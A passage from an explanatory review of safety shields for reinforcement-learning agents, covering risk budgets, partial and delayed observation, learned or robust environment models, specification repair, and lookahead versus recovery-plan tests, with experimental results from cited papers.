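q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

The first condition prevents the allowance from growing on average. The second rules out an allowance too small for any policy to meet. In an unsafe state β is 1, so the allowance there must also be 1. Since the average allowance starts at p and never rises, the probability of reaching an unsafe state can't exceed p, however long the run lasts. The paper proves this for every policy that chooses its actions based on the current state and allowance.

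Suppose the delivery robot starts with a risk allowance of 5%, and each step of driving quickly carries a 1% risk of a crash. If the robot survives the first quick step, its new allowance is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 4.04%. After five quick steps, its total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, and the remaining allowance is about 0.1%. That is too little for the robot to choose a sixth quick step with certainty, but the shield also permits random choices, so it could still drive quickly on that step with a probability of about 10%. A per-step threshold cannot distinguish the first quick step from the sixth, because the robot's surroundings are the same in both cases and only its history differs.

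The shield's values for β must never be too low. The simple calculation that starts from 0 approaches β from below, so stopping it early would make the environment look safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which gives an upper bound on β with a known maximum error.

They tested the shield in six simulated environments, with risk limits from 0.1% to 5%. In one, the agent had to cross a bridge over lava on a 20-by-20 grid, where 4% of its moves went in a random direction. Another was a version of *Pac-Man* with one ghost and a 1% risk limit. Its safety model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. They compared PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with and without the shield, and also tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which learn to respect a safety limit during training.

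The shielded agent stayed within the risk limit in every environment, both during and after training. On the bridge and in two grids with bombs, it reached the maximum reward of 1 or came close. It usually learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO, and much more slowly on the bridge, where plain PPO headed straight for the goal and ignored the lava. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the limit, but neither found the best reward in every environment.

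The guarantee requires correct transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. *ProSh* (2025) works without a known model and attaches a similar budget to each state, but its guarantee is weaker. Its budget limits the expected discounted cost, in which later harm counts for less, and its conditions hold only approximately.

### Slippery tiles and a worst-case opponent

Per-step thresholds are still in use, partly because they are simple to apply. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present TempestPy, a library that adds shields to common training software. Its shields allow actions whose risk is at most a fixed threshold. If no action qualifies, they allow the least risky ones. The researchers also built MiniGridSafe, which adds chance events and moving opponents to MiniGrid, a popular set of grid environments, and generates the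 safety model automatically.

In one of its environments, the agent must reach a goal near lava by crossing tiles where it has a 10% chance of slipping north or south. The researchers trained agents with a 1% threshold shield, a 0.1% threshold shield and no shield, five times each. The shielded agents kept some distance from the lava and earned high rewards early in training, with only a few falls. The unshielded agents eventually earned reasonable rewards too but kept falling in. A few falls are expected with this kind of shield because its threshold is above zero and applies to each action separately.

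The other environment contains an opponent that patrols the grid and catches the agent if they meet. The model is a stochastic game, in which some results depend on chance and the opponent always picks the worst move for the agent. It assigns no probabilities to the opponent's moves. The formula for β therefore takes the highest risk over the opponent's moves and the lowest over the agent's.

With the threshold set to zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the number of times the opponent caught it rose steadily throughout training. The opponent followed a fixed patrol route, but as in the test with two drones, the guarantee did not depend on that. The shielded agent could also learn its task without first learning to evade. A threshold of zero is possible here because the agent can avoid the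 opponent completely. On the slippery tiles, the same threshold could rule out every route to the goal.

TempestPy lists every state of the model individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces.

### When the agent cannot see the state

All these tests assume that the shield knows the current state. But a robot may know only that it is in one of several similar corridors. The shield then has to work with the belief support, which is the set of every state, however unlikely, that is consistent with the robot's past actions and observations.

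A set B can be unsafe to start from even if every state in it would be safe for an agent that knew which state it was in. Suppose a robot in a dark corridor has to move left or right at each step, and there is a pit on one side. If it knew which side, it could move the other way, but without that knowledge neither move is certain to avoid the pit. If the robot could first switch on a lamp, it would learn where the pit is and could move safely.

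After each step, the shield updates the set. If the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : s′ produces observation z, and P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B}

The winning region is now a collection of such sets. The shield allows an action only if, for every observation that might follow, the new set belongs to that collection. For a pure safety property, the algorithm that finds W also works on sets of states. It begins by discarding every set that contains an unsafe state. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) show in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that removing states from a winning set always leaves a winning set, because less uncertainty leaves fewer possible results. Combining two winning sets is safe only if a single policy wins from both, and no such policy exists in the dark corridor.

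The formula for B′ depends only on whether each probability is above zero, because any path to an unsafe state with positive probability violates the requirement that the agent never reach one. Changing a transition's probability from 1% to 40% doesn't create or remove a path, so the winning region stays the same. The shield therefore needs only the graph of possible transitions. But this is the yes-or-no test again, so the shield may again block every action if each one carries some risk.

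The winning region is hard to compute because the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states. Ten indistinguishable states give 1,023 non-empty sets, and thirty give more than a billion. Junges and colleagues avoid listing them all. Their program searches for simple policies that are certain to work, records the sets from which those policies win, and then looks for new policies that lead into the sets already found. This method can handle models with billions of sets, but it may miss part of the winning region, which makes the shield stricter than necessary.

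*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) combines these shields with modern learning algorithms. Its shields also keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it can't be sure of reaching its goal. The paper shows that if a shield only has to ensure safety, the graph may include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes every transition that can. If the shield also has to ensure that the agent can reach its goal, the graph must be exact.

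The experiments used six grid environments, with tasks such as avoiding moving robots, catching an intruder, or reaching a goal without running out of fuel. In the main experiment, each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and an episode could contain at most one violation. In two settings, the researchers removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or by applying it less and less often. The table gives the average number of violations across the six environments.

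| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents learned a lot from the shield, especially when Carr and colleagues removed it gradually, but they still needed it. The researchers also gave some unshielded agents the set of possible states as extra information. This often helped the agents learn faster but didn't make them safe, because the set summarises the past and doesn't indicate which actions lead to trouble later.

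The shield also made it easier to find rewards. In an environment with hidden obstacles, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield. With a shield, it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. The shield helped only a little in *Evade*, where the agent must get past a moving robot, because the collisions it prevented were already very unlikely. In one run, the shield blocked moves to the south and east, and the agent used a scan to narrow down where the robot might be.

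### Deciding on old information

Because of sensor and network delays, a shield may have to judge an action before it receives the current state. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, designed shields for a known maximum delay of d steps. The shield uses the state from d steps ago and the agent's actions since then to work out the possible current states, which depend on how the environment behaved in the meantime. It has to choose an action that keeps the agent safe in all of them.

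The agent may be unable to stay safe even if every state in this set belongs to the ordinary winning region, because the next observation will also arrive late. A state may be lost for an agent that has to react d steps later, even though an agent with up-to-date information could escape from it. The algorithm therefore starts with the winning region for no delay and recalculates it for delays of one step, two steps and so on. A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so the algorithm can discard it before continuing. In the worst case, the computation required still grows exponentially with the delay.

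The researchers tested the shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, using a driving program they had made more reckless than usual. In one scenario, two cars approached an intersection without traffic lights. In the other, a car approached pedestrians at a crosswalk. Pedestrians in the model could move 1 metre in any direction during each half-second step. With a delay of three steps, the shield had to allow for a pedestrian being up to 3 metres from the last observed position, so it started braking earlier. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay.

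A further test measured how much the delay reduces the agent's performance. A robot on a grid collected treasures while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent any collision. Over 100 games of 2,000 steps each, the robot collected an average of 42.5 treasures per game with no delay, and the shield stepped in 90.9 times. With a delay of three steps, those averages were 26.8 and 122. The shield kept the robot farther from the child's last known position because the child could have moved closer since then.

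No collisions occurred in the driving tests, but in the pedestrian scenario the car occasionally entered states in which the shield had no safe action available, which a correct shield should never allow. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors in the model, which divided continuous positions and speeds into coarse steps.

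## Where does the model of the environment come from, and what if it is wrong?

A shield blocks the right steps only if its model of the environment is right. The rounding errors in the pedestrian test are a mild example of a model being wrong. In most of the experiments above, the researchers wrote the model by hand or took it from a simulator. Outside a simulator, a designer may be unable to do either.

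### Two environments with the same history

A test for doomed prefixes needs a model of the environment, even though that model may be wrong. Suppose two computer systems each run the backup from the earlier example. In the first, an administrator can reissue a lost key at once, while in the second nobody can. In both systems, an agent has spent a hundred steps waiting and renewing and has never revoked the key, so the two histories are identical. With the countdown at 3, the agent now proposes to revoke the key. This is harmless in the first system but dooms the history in the second.

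A test that uses only the history must give the same answer in both systems, so it either wrongly allows the step in the second or blocks a harmless step in the first. Watching the agent wait and renew for another thousand steps would not help, because the systems differ only in what follows an action that the agent has never taken. To tell them apart, the test needs information about what would follow that action, and that information is a model, whether it is an automaton, a language model's forecast or a person's mental picture of the system.

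Refusing every unfamiliar step doesn't work either, because it also relies on an assumption about the environment, that familiar steps will remain safe. In another system with the same history, the hundred-and-first renewal might fail.

The proof of minimal interference by Alshiekh and colleagues relies on a twin environment of this kind.

### What the model has to contain

The model has to include every behaviour of the real environment that matters for safety, but it may also include behaviour that never occurs. Alshiekh and colleagues call such a model conservative. Formally, every sequence that the environment can produce must keep the model automaton in its accepted states.

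The model must allow everything the environment can do, but it may also allow more, so a designer can build one without knowing the environment exactly. In the water tank, the model specifies only that between 1 and 2 litres enter each second while the valve is open. That covers a steady flow of 1.3 litres, a flow that varies at random, and a flow controlled by somebody who wants the tank to overflow. A model with finitely many states can also cover an environment that has infinitely many states.

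The model can leave out details that don't affect safety. It can also leave out rewards, because the agent learns those itself. As the previous section showed, it doesn't need exact probabilities if the shield allows only actions with no risk. A shield that permits a small risk needs the probabilities, or at least bounds on them.

Leaving out a detail that affects safety makes the shield stricter. If the labels for the car near the cliff don't record whether the road is wet, the shield has to treat every road as wet.

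### The state counted as won

In their safety game, Alshiekh and colleagues count a state as safe once the environment has done something that the model excludes. They merge all such states into one "paradise state", from which the agent always wins.

A failure of the model counts as a win because, if it counted as a loss, the environment could win at any moment by doing something the model excludes, such as adding 50 litres to the tank in one second. No state would then be safe, and the winning region would be empty.

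The shield stops protecting the agent once the model has failed. Every action in the paradise state leads back to that state, which belongs to the winning region, so the shield allows them all.

Suppose a pressure surge raises the inflow to 3 litres per second, although the model allows at most 2. At 93 litres the shield lets the agent open the valve. After one second the level is 96, and a shield that reads the exact level detects that the model is wrong, since the level should be at most 95. But the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, because closing it early would break the rule that protects it from wear. If the surge continues and nobody draws water, the tank reaches 102 litres and overflows.

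The guarantee formally lapses one second after the valve opens, when the environment first departs from the model. But in the real environment, the history was already doomed when the valve opened, even though everything up to that moment had fitted the model. So even when the model has been right so far, the shield's approval of a step depends on the model being right about the future.

### Omitting behaviour and allowing too much

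A model can be wrong in two ways, with opposite effects. In the backup example, an agent might have the key and propose to wait when the countdown is at 2.

| What the countdown really does | What the model includes | Effect on the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 or 2 | Only falls of 1 | It allows waiting, and the backup may expire |
| Always falls by 1 | Falls of 1 or 2 | It blocks waiting, which is harmless |

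Omitting behaviour from the model of the environment is more dangerous than allowing too much, but allowing too much can empty the winning region and make the shield useless. In the previous section, the possibility of a failed renewal emptied it.

An omission from the model is discovered when the omitted event happens, which may be too late, while excess behaviour may never be discovered because no number of observations can prove that an event is impossible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the Clopper-Pearson confidence interval, a standard statistical method. Suppose the agent waits 1,000 times and the countdown falls by 1 every time. The 95% interval for the probability of a fall by 2 still runs from 0 to about 0.37%.

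A common way around this is to assume that every possible event has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 1%, then 368 identical results in a row are enough to rule out any other result at the same level of confidence. But the minimum is itself part of the model, and it excludes rarer events by assumption. If the countdown falls by 2 once in 10,000 steps, the conclusion will be wrong.

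### Learning which steps are dooming

The agent could learn the model from experience instead of having it written by hand, but it may have to take dooming steps to find out which steps are dooming. For example, an agent can revoke its key to find out whether anyone will reissue it, but if nobody will, the experiment dooms the backup. When chance is involved, one experiment isn't enough. By the same calculation as above, showing that a step leads to harm less than 1% of the time takes 368 trials without any harm. Each trial has to run long enough for the harm to appear, which means 30 steps when the countdown is 30.

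A shield can also prevent its own correction, because the agent never takes a step that the shield wrongly blocks and so collects no evidence that the step was safe. Any method for learning the model must therefore accept some losses, run the trials where losses are harmless, or assume enough in advance to make some trials unnecessary.

### Learning an automaton from failures

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs no prior knowledge of the environment. The method aims to reduce the number of undesired events during training but doesn't guarantee that it will prevent them all.

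While the agent trains, a program records its actions and the environment's responses. It arranges them in a tree with one state for each recorded sequence, then merges states that seem to behave alike. The resulting automaton fits everything recorded so far and also makes predictions about sequences the agent has never tried. The program computes a shield from this automaton in the usual way, by solving a safety game, and updates it regularly. The shield can therefore block an early step towards a known kind of failure. It can even block a step the agent has never taken, if the program has merged the current state with one from which a failure followed.

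The standard merging algorithm, RPNI, merges two states unless the records contain a counterexample. With few records there are few counterexamples, so many safe actions look unsafe and the shield blocks exploration the agent needs. Waga and colleagues changed the algorithm to merge states only if a long recorded example supports the merge. They also made the shield allow any action it has no evidence about.

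In their experiments, the shield significantly reduced undesired events during training and often improved the final controller. They compared it with training without a shield and with an earlier method that also learns a model but doesn't merge observations. Because the shield allows actions whose outcomes the model doesn't yet cover, a new kind of failure generally has to happen at least once before the shield can prevent it.

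### Sampling in a simulator

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues run the dangerous trials in a simulator. They use the records to estimate a range for each transition probability rather than a single value.

The backup example shows why the range matters. Suppose renewing fails 1% of the time and a designer tests it 50 times. There is a 61% chance that it never fails in those tests. The best single estimate of the failure rate would then be zero, and a shield based on that estimate would treat renewing as risk-free. The 95% confidence interval, however, would run from 0 to about 7%. If the designer wants to be 95% confident that 1,000 such intervals all contain the true failure rates, each has to be wider, and this one would reach about 19%.

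The shield assumes the worst values in these ranges. If U(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that the data allow for action a in state s, the formula for the lowest attainable risk becomes

β(s) = minₐ max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · β(s′)

The agent picks the action, and an imaginary opponent picks the probabilities. The rest works like the risk allowance in the previous section, except that the average allowance after a step must not exceed the current allowance even under the worst distribution in U(s, a).

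The researchers prove that if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy the shield permits stays within the risk limit for the whole run. The ranges contain the true values with a chosen level of confidence, which was 95% in the experiments. They also prove that the shield permits every policy that is safe for every set of values in the ranges, provided that the shield uses the exact β and the safety model includes everything such a policy depends on.

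The experiments used two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid with bombs, and *Pac-Man*. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, and compared their robust shield with one based on single best estimates. The best-estimate shield often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate numbers of samples it frequently failed to meet the required probability of staying safe. The robust shield met this requirement in every test where the researchers could build one. They could not build one for a slippery version of *Pac-Man* with few samples, because the ranges were so wide that no policy could meet the requirement. With more samples, the robust shields earned rewards close to those of a shield that used the true probabilities.

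Each safety measurement came from only 15 episodes and three training runs, so the measured rates are rough, and the assurance comes mainly from the proof. The proof requires knowing either the graph of possible transitions or the minimum probability of each transition. It also requires samples from every state, including the dangerous ones. A simulator can supply these samples without harm, but somebody first has to build one that matches the real environment in everything that affects safety.

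### Updating the shield while the agent learns

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. All the data come from the agent's own runs, where violations count, rather than from a separate sampling stage. Every 1,000 training episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

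In its standard setting, the shield allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest one and any others within one percentage point of it.

The researchers compared a robust shield, which assumes the worst value in each range, with an optimistic one, which assumes the best. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it.

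Brorholt and colleagues found that a robust shield could prevent its own correction in the way described above. It blocked actions that the data had shown to be risky as well as actions with little data, and could not distinguish between them. They therefore let the agent bypass the shield during training. At each training step, there is a 5% chance that the agent picks at random from all its actions, including the blocked ones, which makes five such picks on average in a 100-step episode. As a result, the shield makes violations rarer during training but cannot rule them out.

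They tested the method in five small simulated environments, with 100 repetitions of each setting. In one, the agent chose at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping at each step. After training without a shield, it earned 9.57 on average, but 40% of its episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, it earned 5.12 and none were unsafe. In another, the agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, it earned 30.35 and 99% of its episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, it earned 8.27 and about 4% were unsafe. A shield that used the true probabilities was about as safe but let the agent earn 19.86, so having to learn the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half in this environment.

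The robust shield did not always produce the safer policy. In a simulation of two aircraft on crossing paths, the agent tended to find a mediocre route early. It used that route often, so the data about it became precise, which made the route look safer than others the agent had hardly tried. The robust shield then kept the agent on that route, even though an unexplored one may have been safer. An optimistic shield let the agent explore more.

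More frequent updates did not reliably help either. The table gives the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy. In the antlion environment, an ant has to get past a predator without slipping towards it.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 8.2% |

Near the gravity well, the most frequent updates gave perfect safety but an average reward of only −2.32, compared with 12.92 for the least frequent. A shield that changes during training also disturbs learning. In three of the environments, the agent's reward dropped after the first update, because changing the allowed actions in effect gave the agent a new environment to adapt to.

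### Growing a region from a safe start

One can also start with a small region known to be safe and enlarge it as data come in. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) do this in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* for environments with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. They look for a set of states from which the agent can stay inside the set for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Like the algorithm for the winning region, theirs starts with all the safe states and narrows them down.

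The transition probabilities are unknown, so the algorithm needs a cautious estimate of them. The researchers assume that the probabilities are a weighted sum of known functions of the state and action, called features, with unknown weights. The program fits the weights to the data and computes a score for each action:

score = predicted probability of staying in the set − margin for uncertainty

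The margin is small for actions similar to those in the data and large for unfamiliar ones. The agent may take only actions that score at least 1 − ε. It can learn about a step without taking it because data from one state also inform the estimates for other states with similar features. If the chosen features describe the environment badly, those estimates can be wrong in states the agent has never visited.

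A region that a program selects because it looks safe in the data may look safe only by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one dataset to find a candidate region and an independent dataset to test it. They prove that if the candidate passes, it has the required property with a chosen level of confidence.

Hashimoto and colleagues tried the shield on a version of MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Leaving a given range of positions and speeds counted as unsafe. They trained two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, 30 times each with and without the shield. For each algorithm, only 9 of the 30 runs without the shield were free of unsafe steps, compared with all 30 with it. With the shield, the number of runs in which the car reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for DQN but fell from 23 to 20 for SARSA. They suggest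 that the shield blocked some of the vigorous movements that build up speed.

This is a small test with two state variables and three actions. The researchers also set the uncertainty margin by hand, separately from the theorem's confidence levels, so the perfect safety record is an experimental result and does not follow from the proof.

### Repairing the rules when an assumption fails

All of these methods estimate the environment's behaviour from data. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a handwritten model and changes it when the environment's behaviour contradicts it. The designer lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must keep as long as the assumptions hold. A checker compares each step with the assumptions. If a step violates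 one, the system pauses the agent and repairs the lists, whereas the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues would enter the paradise state and allow every action.

The main example is a pump in a mine. The pump has to run after the water is high, to prevent flooding, and it has to be off after methane appears, to prevent an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules require the pump to be both on and off at the next step. The history is then a bad prefix, because whatever the controller does, it will break one of the rules.

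The repair program first weakens the assumptions until they fit what has just happened. It then checks whether any controller could still keep all the guarantees. If none could, it weakens the guarantees as well. In the mine example, the weakened guarantee is that the pump must run after high water unless there is methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired assumptions fit the observed history and still allow everything the old ones allowed, and that some controller can keep the repaired guarantees from the current state onwards.

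The check can also reveal assumptions the designer never wrote down. When the researchers added the requirement that high water must always clear eventually, no controller could meet it, because methane might stay in the mine forever. They had to add the assumption that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row.

The researchers trained agents in a mine where the original assumption held, then tested them in one where it could fail. In the table, "success" is the share of episodes in which the controller kept the repaired guarantees.

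| Controller | Success in training | Success in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent, unchanging shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, repaired shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

A similar test used *Seaquest*, where the submarine's oxygen ran out twice as fast as in the model once it fell below a certain level. Shields based on the original model failed in nearly every test episode. The repaired shield never let the oxygen run out, but it enforced a weaker requirement to reach divers at certain depths, because the submarine could no longer meet the full requirement safely.

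The perfect scores for the mine therefore measure success by a lower standard. The repair does not restore the original guarantee that the pump always runs after high water, so the mine may flood while methane is present. In *Seaquest*, the submarine still had time to surface after the oxygen began to fall faster. But if the first sign of a wrong assumption comes when harm is already unavoidable, the program can only choose which guarantee to give up.

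## Can a shorter test replace the full winning region?

Even a correct model is of limited use if nobody can compute the winning region W from it. There may be too many states, a fast machine may have to decide within milliseconds, or a person may have to apply the test. Shorter tests look a fixed number of steps ahead, check that a known recovery plan would still work, or check whether the agent could undo the step. None of them reproduces W exactly, and they produce different errors.

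### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

A k-step lookahead accepts a state if the agent can avoid a violation for the next k steps, whatever the environment does. A shield that uses this test blocks an action if any possible next state fails it.

The k-step test accepts exactly Wₖ, the set that remains when the algorithm for W is stopped after k rounds. With k = 0, the test accepts every safe state, which is W₀, the algorithm's starting set. With k = 1, a state passes if it is safe and has an action whose possible results are all safe, which is the condition for remaining after round 1. The same reasoning applies to later rounds, because an agent can be sure of k + 1 safe steps if it has an action after which it can always be sure of k more.

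The algorithm only removes states, so Wₖ contains W. Lookahead therefore never blocks a step that W allows, but it accepts every doomed state that the algorithm would remove in a later round. In the 30-step version of the key-and-backup example, revoking the key at the start passes any check of fewer than 29 further steps, because even a 28-step check ends with the countdown at 1 and the backup intact.

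A k-step lookahead is exact once k is at least the number of rounds in which the algorithm removes something. For some requirements that number is small. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) calls a requirement shallow if a safe strategy always existed at most 10 frames before the violation. In *Assault*, for example, the gun overheats after too many shots, but the player can prevent this by not firing, even in the last frame before it happens. The requirement to hit at least one pin in *Bowling* is not shallow, because the ball leaves the player's hand hundreds of frames before it misses.

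Researchers wrote 43 safety properties for Atari games and tested existing agents on them. Every agent violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 were satisfied by all the agents. They then added a shield that runs the game's emulator five steps ahead. With this shield, two of the agents, DQN and IQN, satisfied all the shallow properties without further training. But DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield, and IQN violated 21.

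The number of possible paths grows exponentially as the shield looks further ahead. With 18 possible actions, there are up to 1.9 million paths of five steps and 3.6 trillion of ten. The shield of Giacobbe and colleagues usually avoids most of this work by trying the agent's own choices first and searching for others only if those lead to a violation. If no action has a safe path, the shield uses the agent's original choice.

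A shield can look further ahead by simulating a simplified model instead of the full environment. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an earlier method that looks 15 steps ahead in a learned model, and calls it fairly short-sighted. The paper's own method adds a safety critic, a learned estimate of the danger that remains when the simulation ends. If the critic could recognise W perfectly, looking one step ahead would be enough. With an imperfect critic, the shield can block safe steps or allow dooming ones.

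### Keeping a recovery plan

A recovery plan is a fixed course of action known to keep the system safe when started from a given state. The recovery-plan test allows a step only if such a plan would still work afterwards. It checks one course of action instead of searching all of them.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which an automatic system of this general kind saved a pilot's life. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

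Keeping a simple, trusted controller in reserve goes back at least to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the design, which was meant for factories that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. In one demonstration, audience members put bugs of their choice into a program that was balancing an inverted pendulum, and the bugs could not make the control worse than it had been before.

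For systems with discrete states, the 1995 report measures the safety margin by the smallest number of hazardous states between normal operation and an accident. This distance does not show whether the agent can still avoid the accident. An agent with the key can renew the backup even at a countdown of 1, one step from expiry. Without the key, expiry is certain even at a countdown of 29.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives a test that does take recovery into account. The system rejects a command from the complex controller if it might lead to a state that the simple controller could not stabilise. It accepts any other command, even if nobody can tell whether the command is correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller is new and complex. The backup controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with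 more than 25 years of service, and the main controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a set of states recoverable if the backup controller, starting anywhere in the set, keeps the system inside it and never breaks a safety rule. So that the backup takes over in time, designers often shrink this set by the greatest distance the system could move in one time step.

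### Checking the plan as the system runs

Working out the recoverable states in advance can also take too long. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, checks only the states that the system is about to enter. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates the action that the learned policy proposes.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
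3. If the backup policy reaches a resting state without a violation, the shield allows the proposed action. Otherwise it carries out the backup policy's action.

A resting state, such as standing still for a walking robot, is one from which a simple controller can keep the system safe forever. The plan has to end in a resting state because otherwise the simulation would show only that the plan is safe for N steps.

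Bastani proves by induction that the system stays safe. The system starts in a state from which the plan works. If the shield allows an action, it has checked that the plan will still work afterwards. If it refuses, it carries out the next action of the current plan, and the rest of that plan still works. A safe action is therefore always available, whereas a lookahead shield can reach a state with no safe action. The shield simulates only one path, so its computation time is proportional to N. If the check takes too long, the shield can refuse the action without losing the guarantee.

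Bastani tested the method on a cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole, with N = 100. In runs of 200 steps, the shielded cart was always safe but did not travel as far as the unshielded one, which also happened to be safe. When Bastani lengthened the runs to 1,000 steps, the share of safe states fell almost to zero without the shield and remained at 100% with it. A version of the shield with no plan for returning to rest was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because this shield confined it to the small region around its resting states.

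The proof assumes an exact model with no randomness. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) allows for random disturbances by simulating the backup policy many times. For each future step, it draws a box around all the simulated states. The plan passes if every box contains only safe states and the last box lies in a region around a resting state. A plan that passes will probably work from the next state, but the test can't guarantee safety forever because a large disturbance could occur at any step.

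In tests with a cart and pole and with a moving particle that had to avoid obstacles, their shield had a perfect safety record. In the hardest environment, the chance of reaching the goal fell by about 20%. The perfect record doesn't follow from their theorem, because they sped up the method with two shortcuts that break the theorem's assumptions. They also used only 1,500 samples, which for a system with four state variables gives a bound of about 16% on the chance of leaving the box at any one step, at 99% confidence.

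An unproven program, such as a neural network, can write the plan if a checker verifies it. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the program writes a new plan at every step, which must begin with the action that the main controller proposes. The checker accepts the plan only if it keeps the system safe forever under every disturbance in the model. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the system continues with the last plan that passed. For a group of fast aircraft, a plan might be to fly in circles that don't cross, which gives people time to intervene. In one simulation, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

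The safety proof requires only a working plan at the start and a checker that never accepts a bad one. A checker that rejects every new plan meets this condition, so a separate proof shows when the shield will not override the main controller. That proof requires the planner to find a safe plan whenever one exists and the checker to accept it.

The method still needs a model of the system's behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), for example, combines a recovery test with a statistical model. Time is the other constraint. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), conditions worked out in advance are quick to check but can be too strict, while proofs made during operation are less strict, but small onboard computers may not finish them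 in time.

### A bracket around the winning region

Let R be the set of states from which a known recovery plan works. W contains every state from which some strategy keeps the system safe, and the plan is such a strategy, so R lies inside W. Together with the result for lookahead, this gives

R ⊆ W ⊆ Wₖ

In the backup example with a 30-step countdown, suppose the only known plan is to call an operator, who takes one step to arrive and then renews the backup at every step. The plan needs the key and a countdown of at least 2. The table compares the tests on the 60 safe states.

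| Test | States it accepts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery plan | Key, countdown 2 to 30 | 29 |
| Winning region | Key, any countdown | 30 |
| Ten-step lookahead | Key, any countdown; no key, countdown 11 to 30 | 50 |

When the agent has its key and the countdown is at 2, the recovery-plan test blocks waiting because the operator would arrive too late from a countdown of 1. But waiting is safe, since the agent could renew the backup itself. Ten-step lookahead makes the opposite mistake and allows an unsafe action, because it lets the agent revoke its key at any countdown from 12 to 30.

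A step that passes the recovery-plan test is safe, and a step that fails the lookahead gives up the guarantee of safety. If a step fails the recovery-plan test but passes the lookahead, the tests don't show whether it is safe, so a shield that has to guarantee safety must refuse it. A designer can leave fewer steps undecided by adding more plans or looking further ahead. Both tests depend on the model, so if the model wrongly includes an administrator who reissues lost keys, even the recovery-plan test may approve the revocation.

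### Asking whether the agent could undo the step

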